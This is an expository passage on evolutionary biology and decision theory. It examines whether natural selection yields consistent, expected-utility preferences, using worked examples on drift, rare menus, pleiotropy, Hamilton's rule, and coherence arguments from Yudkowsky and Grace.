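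The same thing happens within a single individual when selection favours a *mixed strategy*, a rule that picks among options at random with fixed probabilities. If a mixed strategy is evolutionarily stable, every option it uses earns the same payoff against that strategy. If one option paid more than the others, a mutant that used it more often would do better than the rest of the population. *MA3662 Lecture 16*, a set of lecture notes, derives this property as a step towards a theorem from Tim Bishop and Chris Cannings's 1978 work on animal contests.

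Geritz (2011) applies the property to parents that either stay with the brood or leave. Raising the brood has a total cost C, and the young are worth V to each parent. (This V is a number, not the function above.) If both parents stay, they split the cost; if only one stays, it bears the full cost; if both leave, the young die. Let p be the probability that the partner stays. The payoff is V − C + pC/2 for staying and pV for leaving. With V = 4 and C = 2, the two payoffs are equal when p = 2/3, and both are then 8/3.

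Parents in this population stay twice as often as they leave, even though the two options are equally fit. They stay with frequency 2/3 because that frequency makes the partner's two options equally fit, and it changes with the cost of care. If C rises to 3, parents stay only 40% of the time, and staying and leaving are again equally fit. An observer could correctly infer that both options are acceptable, but could not infer the strength of a preference from how often each is chosen.

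### Hamilton's rule at the margin

An individual's behaviour also affects copies of its genes in relatives, which complicates the calculation. In 1964, William Hamilton showed that a helpful act can spread if rb > c, where c is how much the act reduces the helper's own reproduction, b is how much it increases the recipient's (not the curvature above), and r is their *relatedness*, a measure of how much more likely they are than random members of the population to share genes. When helping is a matter of degree, selection increases it until rb = c for the last small amount of help, so Hamilton's rule becomes a first-order condition like the one for clutch size.

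Suppose a bird spends h hours a day feeding its sister's chicks. This adds 2h young to the sister's brood and reduces the helper's own brood by h²/2, and relatedness r is 1/2. A little more help adds to the sister's brood at a rate of 2 young per hour, which counts as 1 after weighting by relatedness, and reduces the helper's own at a rate of h. The two rates are equal at one hour. At this point the observer can infer that one of the helper's own young trades against two of its sister's. But the full hour reduced the helper's brood by half a chick and added two to its sister's, so anyone who used the totals would wrongly infer a rate of one to four. The marginal rate also does not show how the bird would rank no help against three hours of it.

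A stronger claim is that the bird behaves as if it were maximising its own reproduction plus half of its sister's. Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015) tested claims of this kind in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?* by asking whether any goal function for individuals picks out exactly the uninvadable strategies.

### Testing goal functions in an island population

Their model has infinitely many islands, with N adults on each. Individuals reproduce asexually and inherit a complete strategy for social interactions. In each period, the adults on an island interact, produce many young, and then survive or die. Some young stay and others move to a random island. The young on each island then compete for the places left by dead adults, so that N adults remain. Because some young stay, neighbours are often relatives. In one version, each island has two adults, exactly one of which dies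 each period, and each young individual migrates with probability m. Relatedness is then (1 − m)/(1 + m), which is 1/3 if half the young migrate and about 0.82 if a tenth do.

A mutant's success in such a population depends on more than one generation. A single mutant founds a local family that grows and shrinks, sends migrants to other islands, and eventually dies out on its own. Its success is measured by *lineage fitness*, the expected number of surviving descendants of a random member of this local family, averaged over the family's whole existence. A strategy is uninvadable if and only if no mutant has a higher lineage fitness than the residents. Lineage fitness cannot serve as an individual's goal, because it compares just two strategies over many generations, whereas a goal function must assign a value to whatever mixture of strategies the individual's neighbours are using now.

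Lehmann and colleagues tried two candidates. The first, close to the textbook account of inclusive fitness, is the individual's own fitness plus each neighbour's fitness weighted by relatedness. The second counts only the individual's own fitness, averaged over hypothetical cases in which some of its neighbours copy its strategy. Each case is weighted by the probability that, without selection, the number of neighbours in the individual's local family would equal the number of copying neighbours. For each candidate, they compared the uninvadable strategies with the *Nash equilibria*, the strategies from which no individual could gain by deviating if everyone else used them.

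When the strategy is a single number, the first-order conditions agree. An uninvadable strategy and an equilibrium under either goal function must all satisfy

(effect of own change on own fitness) + r × (N − 1) × (effect of one neighbour's change on own fitness) = 0.

This is Hamilton's rule again, with the neighbours' effects on the individual in place of its effects on them. Both goal functions satisfy the first-order condition, but whether the point is a maximum also depends on second derivatives, which can differ between the two functions.

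A strategy that meets the first-order condition may be uninvadable or an equilibrium under the textbook goal function without being both. Suppose that an individual using strategy x beside a neighbour using y has a fecundity proportional to 1 + αx − βxy − γx². Only one strategy meets the first-order condition for given values of the three parameters and the migration rate. When all three parameters are 1, that strategy is both uninvadable and an equilibrium. When α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 0.01, it is still uninvadable, but if few young migrate, it is not an equilibrium, and individuals pursuing the textbook goal would not all settle on any one strategy. When α = 1, β = −1 and γ = 0.5, the strategy is an equilibrium at low migration, but mutants can invade it.

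Part of the problem is that relatedness is an average. It gives the probability that a neighbour belongs to the same family, but when the effects of two individuals' strategies depend on each other, we also need to know how an individual does when its relatives change their behaviour along with it. The second goal function includes these joint changes and matches uninvadability throughout this example. It can fail when a strategy changes relatedness, for instance because mutants' different behaviour leads them to form larger local families. Both goal functions work if all young migrate to random islands, since relatedness is then zero and each function reduces to the individual's own fitness. The textbook function also works for decisions in which others' actions don't affect fitness, as we have assumed for the bird's clutch.

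A general match appears only under *weak selection*, where social behaviour has a very small effect on reproduction. The composition of local families is then almost the same for every strategy, so an individual's goal function can treat it as fixed. For two neighbours, the function that works is a sum of three terms in the material payoff π, the resources or other returns that an interaction brings:

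(1 − λ)(1 − r) π(x, y) + (1 − λ) r π(x, x) + λ(1 − r) [π(x, y) − π(y, x)].

The first term is the individual's own payoff. The second is the payoff it would receive if its neighbour acted the same way. The third is its advantage over the neighbour, which matters because the two families compete for the same places. λ measures how local that competition is. In the two-adult version of the model, if half the young migrate, the weights are about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.10. Lehmann and colleagues prove that the equilibria under this goal function are exactly the uninvadable strategies under weak selection, however complicated the interaction. The proof covers strategies that affect fecundity or survival but not both, and excludes those that affect migration.

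Even this result doesn't let an observer identify a unique goal function. Lehmann and colleagues note that any function that ranks the strategies in the same order would fit equally well. Some functions that rank the rejected strategies differently could also fit, because the test compares only the top-ranked strategies.

Alger gives a social example. An altruist with relatedness r values its own fitness plus r times its partner's. A type she calls *Homo moralis* puts weight 1 − r on its own fitness and weight r on the fitness it would have if its partner acted as it does. Suppose two individuals fish in the same lake, and an effort of x against a partner's y yields a fitness of (10 − y/2)x − x². If r is 1/2, a population of either type settles on an effort of about 3.64, compared with 4 for unrelated individuals who care only about their own fitness. An observer could not tell the two types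 apart at that equilibrium, however long they watched, and selection on fishing alone could not favour one over the other.

The two types behave differently in the Stag Hunt. Suppose that a stag is worth 3, r is again 1/2, and everyone else is hunting hares. An altruist that switched to the stag would catch nothing while its partner still caught a hare. It would value that outcome at 0.5, against 1.5 for staying with hares, so it stays. *Homo moralis* values hunting hares at 1. It values switching at 1.5, half of the 3 that each would get if the partner switched too, so it switches.

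## Selective neutrality: choices that selection does not shape

Biologists speak of *selective neutrality* when a fitness difference is zero, or too small for selection to outweigh chance. For example, selection cannot separate an altruist from a *Homo moralis* that fishes with the same effort, so chance determines which becomes more common. Chance can also determine the outcome when one choice rule is only slightly fitter than another, or is much fitter but only on a menu that agents rarely face. The argument from selection to expected utility requires agents to choose the fittest option from every menu, so it fails wherever a menu is neutral.

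### Genetic drift

Most animals carry two copies of each gene and pass one at random to each of their young. A population of N birds therefore has 2N copies, and some leave more descendants than others by luck alone. *Genetic drift* is the resulting random change in how common each version of a gene is. Suppose N is 10,000 and half of the 20,000 copies are one version. If neither version affects fitness, that version's share typically changes by about a third of a percentage point in one generation. Such changes accumulate in no particular direction until one version has replaced the other and become *fixed*.

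A new mutation starts as a single copy. If it is neutral, it has the same chance as any other copy of being the ancestor of all the copies in the distant future. Its probability of fixation is therefore 1/(2N), which here is 1 in 20,000. The geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out how selection changes this figure. If one copy changes its carrier's fitness by a proportion s, and two copies change it by 2s, the probability is

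u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

N is now the *effective population size*, the size of an idealised population in which drift would be as strong as in the real one. The formula assumes that this equals the actual population size. When N is 10,000 and a mutation raises fitness by 1%, u is about 0.02. Even a choice rule with this advantage disappears about 98 times out of 100, usually while it is still rare, so it may have to arise many times before it spreads.

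A mutation that lowers fitness by 1% has almost no chance of becoming fixed in this population. The outcome becomes uncertain when the effect is close to 1/(2N), or 0.00005. A harmful mutation with exactly that effect becomes fixed 31% as often as a neutral one. Mutations with effects well below 1/(2N) are *effectively neutral*. According to *Molecular Population Genetics*, Kimura proposed in the 1960s that most molecular differences within and between species are neutral, and Tomoko Ohta extended his theory in the 1970s. Her version covers mutations whose effects are small but not zero, and these matter most for choice.

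### Rare menus

Suppose a variant makes a bird choose badly from one menu and has no other effect. A share f of the birds meets that menu, and a bad choice costs a fraction c of fitness. Compared with other birds, carriers have an average fitness of

(1 − f) × 1 + f × (1 − c) = 1 − fc.

The strength of selection on the response is therefore the frequency of the menu multiplied by the fitness lost by choosing badly from it. The table shows what happens to a variant with a 1% fitness loss in a population of 10,000.

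| Birds that meet the menu | Average loss of fitness | Fixation compared with a neutral variant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all | 0.01 | practically never |
| 1 in 10 | 0.001 | practically never |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 7% as often |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 | 81% as often |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.000001 | 98% as often |

The birds that meet the rare menu lose just as much as before, but there are so few of them that the variant's fate depends mostly on the luck of its other carriers. In a population of a million, the threshold would be 0.0000005 and selection would reliably remove the variant in the fourth row. Selection can therefore shape how an abundant insect chooses from a menu while leaving a scarce bird's choices from the same menu to chance. *Asynchronous abundance fluctuations can drive giant genotype frequency fluctuations* finds that the threshold may be well above its usual value when the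 numbers of different genotypes fluctuate independently.

When selection is this weak, the long-run result also depends on which mutations are common. *Using equilibrium frequencies in models of sequence evolution* treats this result as an equilibrium of selection, drift and mutation. For the menu that one bird in 1,000 meets, a mutation that repairs the response becomes fixed about 1.5 times as often as one that breaks it. If both kinds of mutation arise equally often, the population will have the better response about 60% of the time. But there are usually more ways to break a response than to repair it, and if harmful mutations are ten times as common, the figure falls to 13%.

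A menu can also be rare because it appears only in some generations. Van Dyken and Wade (2010), in *The Genetic Signature of Conditional Expression*, modelled genes that every individual carries but only a fraction uses, and found that rarity in time weakens selection about as much as rarity in space. Selection on a menu that every bird faces once in 1,000 generations is therefore roughly as weak as selection on one that a bird in 1,000 faces in every generation. This equivalence fails when the gaps are much longer. A neutral mutation that becomes fixed takes about 4N generations on average, which is 40,000 here, so a harmful response to a menu that appears once in 100,000 generations could spread to the whole population before the menu appeared and the response harmed any bird.

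### Evidence from genes that are seldom active

Biologists can test Van Dyken and Wade's model because it predicts that a gene active in fewer individuals will vary more in sequence within a species and differ more between species. This is because more of the gene's possible mutations are effectively neutral. Beneficial mutations in the gene should also spread less easily.

The amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* provides a test because it lives as single cells and becomes social only when food runs out. Many cells then gather and build a stalk that carries spores. *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes* compared the genomes of 67 strains and found that the genes for this social stage were more variable and had evolved faster than others. The patterns fitted relaxed selection better than an arms race between cheating and cooperating strains. Variation was also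 raised in non-social genes that were inactive throughout the observed life cycle, which makes it more likely that the cause is inactivity and not social life. *Weaker selection on genes with treatment-specific expression* reports weaker selection in the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* on genes whose activity depends on growing conditions.

Age has a similar effect, since an animal faces the menus of old age only if it survives that long. *Molecular evolution and the decline of purifying selection with age* reviews findings that in humans and four other mammals, genes most active late in life accumulate changes to their proteins faster. Selection should likewise influence a ten-year-old bird's choices less than a yearling's.

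A rare situation can have even less influence on selection when animals perform poorly in it. *Accumulation of deleterious mutations and the evolutionary cost of being a generalist* (1994) and *Mutational collapse of fitness in marginal habitats* (Kawecki, Barton and Fry, 1997) examine how harmful mutations build up in species that use several habitats. Suppose 2% of young birds come from reed beds. If mutations that do harm only in reeds halve the birds' success there, reeds will produce only about 1% of the young, and selection against the next such mutation will be half as strong. Kawecki, Barton and Fry found that when a marginal habitat's contribution falls below a threshold, this feedback causes fitness there to collapse. Birds could therefore become bad at choosing nest sites among reeds even if the mutations responsible gave them no advantage elsewhere.

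These findings are about genes and habitats. They apply to a choice from a rarely encountered menu only if that choice depends on genes that have little effect on other behaviour.

### Rankings below the top

A bird that ranks caterpillars first and can always find them never has to choose between beetles and seeds. A mutation that reversed its ranking of beetles and seeds would not change its behaviour, so the mutation's probability of fixation would be exactly 1/(2N).

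The unused part of the ranking still changes at a predictable rate. If each copy of the gene has a probability μ of such a mutation per generation, 2Nμ of these mutations arise each generation and a fraction 1/(2N) of them become fixed, so the population's ranking changes about μ times per generation, whatever the population's size. With ten foods and the best always available, the other nine can be ranked in 362,880 strict orders, and selection favours none of these over the others. If at most one food is ever missing, selection can determine the first two places, but the remaining eight foods still have 40,320 possible orders.

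More realistically, foods go missing independently. Suppose each of six foods is absent 10% of the time, and eating the worse of two neighbouring foods in the ranking reduces fitness by 1%. A bird that ranks the second food above the first chooses badly whenever both are present, which is 81% of the time. Reversing the second and third matters only when the first is absent and both of them are present, which is 8.1% of the time. Each further step down the ranking divides this figure by ten. In a population of 10,000, a mutation that reverses the third and fourth foods becomes fixed 13% as often as a neutral one, and a mutation that reverses the fourth and fifth, 85% as often. Selection therefore keeps the top of the ranking in order but has little influence on the order from fourth place down.

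If a disease killed the caterpillars and several other foods, an observer could see the birds choose consistently between the fifth and sixth. The observer would learn a real feature of the birds' choice rule, but almost nothing about which food had been better for their ancestors.

### Decision points that nobody reaches

Game theorists encountered unexpressed choices in games where players move in turn. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers to divide a sum with a responder, who accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose the sum is four units, the proposer can offer either two or one, and responders always accept two. If every proposer offers two, no responder has to decide whether to accept an offer of one.

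A responder who would reject one unit then does as well as a responder who would accept it. But the best offer for proposers depends on how many responders would reject one unit. Offering one yields three units if the responder accepts and none otherwise, so offering two is better as long as more than a third of responders would reject the low offer. If drift reduces the share of rejecters below a third, low offers spread. Responders then face low offers regularly, and selection favours those who accept.

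John Gale, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson analysed this process in 1995, assuming that both proposers and responders keep making errors. They were modelling learning rather than genetic inheritance, but the arithmetic is similar. Suppose a small share e of offers are low by mistake. If payoffs are proportional to fitness, rejecting low offers reduces a responder's fitness by a proportion e/2. Each generation, a share δ of responders also switches to a response picked at random, which pushes the share of rejecters towards one half. When a third of responders are rejecters, selection lowers their share by e/9 and switching raises it by δ/6. The share stays above a third if δ is greater than 2e/3. Equal offers can therefore last indefinitely if responders switch often enough relative to the rate of mistaken low offers.

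Such games also create a problem for the standard definition of evolutionary stability, which requires a strategy to do strictly better than any alternative that a small share of the population uses. Two strategies that differ only at a decision point nobody reaches always tie, so neither can be stable against the other. In 1983 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a weaker condition, which *When will payoff maximization survive?* (Güth and Peleg, 2001) mentions as an option when no strategy meets the standard one. Selten assumed that players sometimes make mistakes, so that they reach every decision point with at least a small probability, and then let the probability of mistakes shrink towards zero.

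In an infinite population, selection can act on responses to even the rarest mistake, but in a finite population some mistakes are too rare for this. With 10,000 responders, rejecting a low offer is at the neutrality threshold when one offer in 10,000 is low, since the rejecter loses half its usual payoff on that occasion. If low offers are much rarer than that, drift and mutation determine how responders would react to one, although under Selten's condition the response would be settled.

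### Preferences that behave alike

In the ultimatum example, individuals inherit a response to each offer. Economists have also modelled individuals who inherit preferences and choose their behaviour based on them. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) surveys this work. It defines two types as *behaviourally distinct* if, whenever everyone else plays an equilibrium strategy of the first type, the second type never chooses anything the first could have chosen. Alger and Weibull showed in 2013 that individuals who maximise their own material payoff are stable against every behaviourally distinct type. This result assumes a very large population with random pairing, in which nobody can observe anyone else's preferences. It does not establish the same stability against types whose behaviour overlaps with that of the payoff maximisers.

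In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, two players each receive 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Payoff maximisers choose A when they expect more than a third of the others to do so. Mutants that value meeting on A at 4 instead of 2 choose A when they expect more than a fifth to do so. While everyone plays A, both types receive 2. As they point out, payoff maximisers are not stable against these mutants, because stability requires a strictly higher payoff. The mutants could drift to any frequency, and an observer could tell the two types apart only if the population changed so that, for instance, a quarter of it played A. The mutants would then continue to choose A while the payoff maximisers switched to B.

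Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya obtained a related result in 2007 for games with finitely many actions. Alger and Weibull report that when preferences are private, individuals in any stable population must play as payoff maximisers would in equilibrium. This restricts what individuals do, but many utility functions produce the required behaviour.

Selection can still favour one of two types that behave alike if their internal states affect fitness differently. Güth and Peleg give the example of adrenaline, which they say shortens life. If one bird defends its nest while intensely alarmed and another defends it equally well while calm, the calm bird may be fitter. Its advantage comes from its physiology and is unrelated to which outcomes either bird prefers.

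### From neutrality to indifference, and from variation to equality

An animal may consistently prefer one of two options even if selection does not separate them. Neutrality describes how a choice rule affects fitness, while indifference is a property of the rule itself. For example, if a neutral mutation that makes birds prefer seeds to beetles becomes fixed, every bird in the population might always take seeds. Animals may also be indifferent between options that differ greatly in fitness. Birds might pick at random between a familiar berry and a newly arrived poisonous one.

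Effective neutrality is also not transitive, whereas indifference in a preference ordering is, so ties in a ranking cannot represent it. For example, six options could each have a fitness 0.00002 lower than the one before. In a population of 10,000, any two neighbours would be effectively neutral, but the first and last would differ by 0.0001, twice the threshold for effective neutrality.

Persistent variation is also weak evidence of equal fitness. Selection sometimes keeps options equally fit, as in the mixed equilibria of the previous section, but harmful variants can also persist because mutation continually replaces them. In a large population, a harmful variant settles at a frequency of about μ/(fc), where μ is the rate at which mutation creates it, f is the fraction of birds that meet the menu, and c is the fitness a bird loses by choosing badly. If μ is 1 in 100,000 and c is 1%, about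 one gene copy in 1,000 is harmful when every bird meets the menu. When only one bird in 100 meets it, about one copy in ten is harmful, and an observer could easily mistake the two variants for equally good ways to choose.

In smaller populations, harmful variants can replace better ones. *Evidence for Widespread Degradation of Gene Control Regions in Hominid Genomes* estimates that humans and chimpanzees have each accumulated about 140,000 slightly harmful mutations that selection would have eliminated in murids, the family of mice and rats. Each mutation probably reduces fitness by less than 0.0001. Drift was too strong for selection to remove these mutations, so their presence does not show that they were at least as good as the alternatives.

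The remaining mistake is to assume that options far from an optimum are neutral because those near it are. With the first clutch-size function, W, a rule that averages d eggs more or fewer than five loses a fraction 0.04d² of its fitness. In a population of 10,000, this loss is below the threshold only within about 0.035 eggs of five. In a population of 1,000, the range extends to 0.11 eggs, so chance can outweigh the disadvantage of averaging 4.9. Two and nine eggs are far outside both ranges. Under W, a bird that lays nine instead of two loses 44% of its expected survivors. Even if only one bird in 5,000 faced that choice, a variant that chose nine would become fixed only 11% as often as a neutral one in the larger population.

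### One mechanism for many menus

A mutation may be unable to change the response to a rare menu without changing other responses, although the discussion so far has assumed that it can. Suppose a bird estimates the energy in each food and takes the food with the highest estimate. A mutation could then reverse its choice between two rarely compared foods only by changing an estimate, which would probably also alter its choices from common menus. Selection acts on the mutation's total effect, which is the fitness loss on each menu multiplied by that menu's frequency and summed over all menus. If the mutation reduces fitness by 1% on a menu that one bird in 1,000 meets and by 0.1% on a menu that every bird meets, the total loss is 0.00101, or 0.101%. Almost all of that loss comes from the common menu, but selection will remove the mutation and so preserve the response to both menus.

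The best reason to think that an animal's choices from common menus could reveal a ranking that also covers rare ones is that the same mechanism may produce both sets of choices. Alger makes the related point that preferences guide individuals even in completely new situations. The later argument that a utility function removes the need for evolution to specify every response separately would explain why selection might favour such a mechanism.

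Wang and DuBose (2025), in *Pleiotropy and the evolutionary stability of plastic phenotypes*, modelled the protection that shared parts provide. *Pleiotropy* is the influence of one gene on several traits. In their model, an underlying trait contributes to a behaviour or structure that is always in use and to another that organisms use only occasionally. Let r be the share of the trait's activity that belongs to the occasional use, and let f be the probability of that use. The strength of selection that keeps the underlying trait near its best value is proportional to

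(f r² + (1 − r)²) / (1 + f).

If f is 1 in 1,000 and the trait serves only the occasional use (r = 1), the strength of selection on the trait is about 0.001. If the trait serves both uses equally (r = 0.5), it is 0.25, or 250 times as strong. If a tenth of the trait's activity serves the common use, selection is nearly 11 times as strong as with no sharing. In simulations of 1,000 asexual individuals over 50 generations without the occasional use, fitness in that use fell quickly when the two uses shared no traits, more slowly when they shared some, and slowest when they shared most.

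When Wang and DuBose also allowed the degree of sharing to evolve in their simulations, the occasional use deteriorated faster. When the occasional use does not arise, only the common use determines whether sharing is beneficial, and in some conditions selection separates the two. Mutations can then damage one without affecting the other. In a 2010 review, Snell-Rood, Van Dyken and colleagues linked the ability to respond differently to different conditions with modular developmental networks, whose parts can operate separately. An animal that treats food, nest sites and mates differently may therefore have separate mechanisms for each, and a mechanism shared across foods would not determine how it chooses a mate.

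Even if the same mechanism continues to govern choices from both common and rare menus, it need not make the fittest choice from a rare one. Suppose larger items usually contain more energy, and birds have evolved to take the largest food available. Once in 1,000 lives, a bird finds a large poisonous caterpillar beside a small seed and takes the caterpillar. Selection on common menus has produced this bad choice. A mutation that corrected it by making birds prefer smaller items would lose far more fitness in other choices than it gained in this one. If the poison reduced fitness by 1%, a mutation that corrected only this choice would be effectively neutral.

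Anyone who relies on a shared mechanism therefore needs evidence that common and rare choices depend on the same inherited parts. To test this, an experimenter could selectively breed birds over many generations for how they choose between caterpillars and beetles, then offer their descendants foods that none of their ancestors had encountered. If one estimate of energy governs both kinds of choice, the change in how the birds choose between caterpillars and beetles should predict the change in how they choose among the new foods. If choices among the new foods stay the same in several selected lines, separate mechanisms are more likely.

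Populations that have long been isolated from each other offer a further test. If separate genes control the response to a rare menu, the populations should differ more in that response than in their responses to common menus. The experimenter would have to raise the birds in the same conditions, because different experience could produce the same pattern. To find out whether the rare choices were also the fittest, the experimenter would still have to count the offspring that followed from each option.

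## Whether selection removes inconsistent choice

An animal's choices may not fit a ranking, even if one mechanism produces them all. According to a well-known argument, selection will make them fit one, because inconsistent choices are wasteful. An animal that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can lose a little at each swap and end up with the option it started with.

### The exploitation argument

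Recall the bird that takes beetles over seeds, seeds over berries and berries over beetles. Suppose that each food has its own patch and that each flight between patches reduces the bird's expected offspring by 0.1%. Starting among the seeds, the bird flies to the beetles, then to the berries, then back to the seeds. It is where it started, and the three flights have cost it 0.3% of its fitness. The general argument has four premises:

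1. An individual with cyclic preferences will give up something small to swap an option for one it prefers.
2. A series of such swaps can lead it back to the option it started with.
3. What it gives up along the way reduces its fitness.
4. Selection removes choice rules that reduce fitness.

Therefore selection removes cyclic preferences.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, describes someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion. He pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom at no charge. He now has the slice he started with and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another strategy, here keeping the first slice, does strictly better.

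He extends the argument from circular trades to rates of exchange. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing. Animals can lose in this way without anyone leading them through circular trades. Suppose a bird flies 20 minutes for a beetle in the morning and ignores one five minutes away in the afternoon. If the value it places on time and on beetles stays the same all day, reversing both decisions would still have given it one beetle, with 15 minutes less flying.

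Yudkowsky concludes that if an agent wastes nothing it values, we can view it as assigning consistent values to everything it wants. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, claims more modestly that the losses give agents an incentive to be consistent. She says this incentive can act in three ways: agents may reform their own preferences, the process that produces agents may favour consistent ones, and consistent agents may outcompete the rest. Natural selection can work through the last two even if no animal notices its own inconsistency. Grace adds that nobody knows how strong the incentive is. Humans still violate expected utility in Allais's problem, despite hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution.

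### Avoiding losses without a complete ranking

Yudkowsky refers to a large family of "coherence theorems" that support expected utility in this way, but the theorems usually cited establish less. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't involve losses. The *complete class theorem* does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. *Dutch book* arguments, which concern bettors who are certain to lose, restrict an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences.

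Completeness is the main difficulty. Suppose a bird cannot rank a beetle against a berry, even when a seed is added to the beetle. If it starts with the beetle and seed, it might swap them for a berry, then swap the berry for a beetle alone. It would have lost the seed, but its preferences did not require either swap. It could have avoided the loss by never taking anything worse than an option it had already turned down. It would then have kept the berry, still without ranking beetles against berries.

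An agent can avoid dominated strategies without having complete preferences, but it cannot then be an expected-utility maximiser. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published exploitation arguments for all four axioms of expected utility theory, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so they don't apply to such an agent.

A bird can also avoid losing the seed through a simpler habit. If its strict preferences contain no cycles, it will never lose the seed as long as it keeps what it has until it finds something it clearly prefers. The policy described above may seem too sophisticated for a bird, because the bird must remember what it has turned down, and the proof that the policy never conflicts with its preferences assumes that it foresees every offer and can plan backwards from the last one. Selection against such losses could produce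 the simpler habit as easily as it could produce a complete ranking.

Gintis's derivation would supply completeness, but only on the assumption that the animal ranks options by fitness. The exploitation argument was attractive because it seemed to establish consistency without that assumption.

### Losses need an environment

The bird with circular preferences loses fitness only if it meets the sequence of choices that leads it around the circle. A bird that has swallowed a beetle cannot exchange it for a berry. An animal choosing among patches or nest sites can return to where it started, but the sequence, like any menu, must also be common enough for selection to act against the preference. In a population of 10,000, the average loss would fall below the neutrality threshold if only one bird in 100 met the sequence.

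A better argument for consistency doesn't require a bird to complete the full circle of choices. Suppose a beetle always adds three units to a bird's fitness, a seed two and a berry one. A bird that takes berries over beetles loses two units whenever it meets that pair, even if it never meets the other pairs. If the three foods have fixed and different values, any circular rule must pick the worse food from at least one pair. This is a more realistic source of selection against cycles than exploitation by traders, which are uncommon in nature, because animals often meet pairs of foods. But the argument depends on each food adding the same amount to fitness whatever the bird's condition and whatever other foods are available.

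### Value that depends on the chooser's state

Biologists' models of foraging often don't assume that an option has a fixed value. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (2004), Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik explain that an option's value depends on both the option's properties and the chooser's state. For a foraging animal, the most important part of that state is often its energy reserves.

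Suppose a bird needs 10 units of energy at dusk to survive the night and has time for one more feed. Seeds give it 2 units safely, worms 3 units with a 2% risk from hawks, and berries 4 units with a 5% risk. With 8 units in reserve, any of them provides enough energy, so seeds are best, then worms, then berries. With 7 units, seeds are not enough and worms are best. With 6, only berries provide enough.

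A bird with 8 units of reserves chooses seeds over worms, one with 7 chooses worms over berries, and one with 6 chooses berries over seeds. Together these choices form a circle, although every bird maximised its chance of survival. An observer can remove this particular circle by testing all three pairs on birds with the same reserves.

### Menus that predict future opportunities

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, describe a different source of cycles. An option that an animal passes over today can insure it against a run of bad luck later, so the value of the option it picks depends on the others available. A simpler model can also produce a cycle.

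A hungry bird has to survive two days, with the same feeding patches available on both. On the first day it looks for food in one of the patches. If it finds food, it can shelter on the second day and is certain to survive. If it finds none, it must look again on the second day, and it starves if it fails again.

| Patch | Chance of escaping predators | Chance of finding food | Chance that a bird still hungry on day two survives there |
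| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thicket | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Hedge | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Field | 75% | 100% | 75% |

If the menu is the thicket and the hedge, a bird that finds no food on the first day will use the hedge on the second, with a 0.4 chance of survival. Its overall chances are therefore

thicket: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52
hedge: 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.56.

It should choose the hedge. If the menu is the hedge and the field, it can fall back on the field instead, with a 0.75 chance of survival:

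hedge: 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.70
field: 0.75.

It should choose the field. If the menu is the thicket and the field, it can again fall back on the field:

thicket: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.80
field: 0.75.

When offered the field and the thicket, the bird should choose the thicket. The fittest rule therefore takes the hedge over the thicket, the field over the hedge and the thicket over the field. The bird starts with the same reserves each time, so the observer has not combined choices made in different states. A bird that followed any fixed ranking of the patches would choose wrongly from at least one pair, and would be at least four percentage points less likely to survive when it met that pair.

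The cycle arises because the thicket is safe but usually has no food. The bird does well to use it on the first day if it can rely on the field on the second. Without the field, the bird does better to accept some danger on the first day so that it doesn't have to depend on the hedge on the second.

With all three patches available, the chances are 0.80 for the thicket, 0.75 for the field and 0.70 for the hedge, so the bird picks the thicket. If the field is missing, it picks the hedge, even though it would not have gone to the field on the first day. This violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the condition that removing an unchosen option does not change the choice. (The von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom is a separate condition, about lotteries.) It also violates *regularity*, the condition that adding an option never makes an existing option more likely to be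 chosen.

In 2013, Peter Trimmer found violations of regularity in two models of a predator choosing which herd to attack. According to *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, his models show that even options an animal never chooses can affect its best decision.

A trader could still exploit the bird in the two-day model by showing it the thicket and the hedge, then the hedge and the field, then the field and the thicket, all before it fed, and charging it for each move. The bird would accept because it treats each menu as a forecast of the next day's, and the trader keeps making that forecast wrong. Where patches usually last two days, the bird would not meet this sequence, and its rule would be the fittest available. If patches often came and went within a morning, selection would favour a different rule. *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*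 (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) makes the general point that a rule can perform well where it evolved and badly in a new setting.

### Prey that may disappear

In 2014 McNamara, Trimmer and Houston obtained similar results for an animal that maximises its long-run rate of energy gain. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives their two premises: the options available now indicate which will be available soon, and the options do not all take the same time to handle. Unlike earlier models, theirs does not rely on changes in the animal's state.

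To see why handling time matters, suppose a bird usually gains one unit of energy per minute, so it forgoes one unit for every minute it spends on a prey item. A lizard yields 13 units and takes ten minutes, for a surplus of 3. A moth yields 3 units and takes one minute, for a surplus of 2. A caterpillar yields 6 units and takes four minutes, also for a surplus of 2. The lizard and the moth will escape if the bird doesn't catch them at once, while the caterpillar will still be there in a minute but not in ten.

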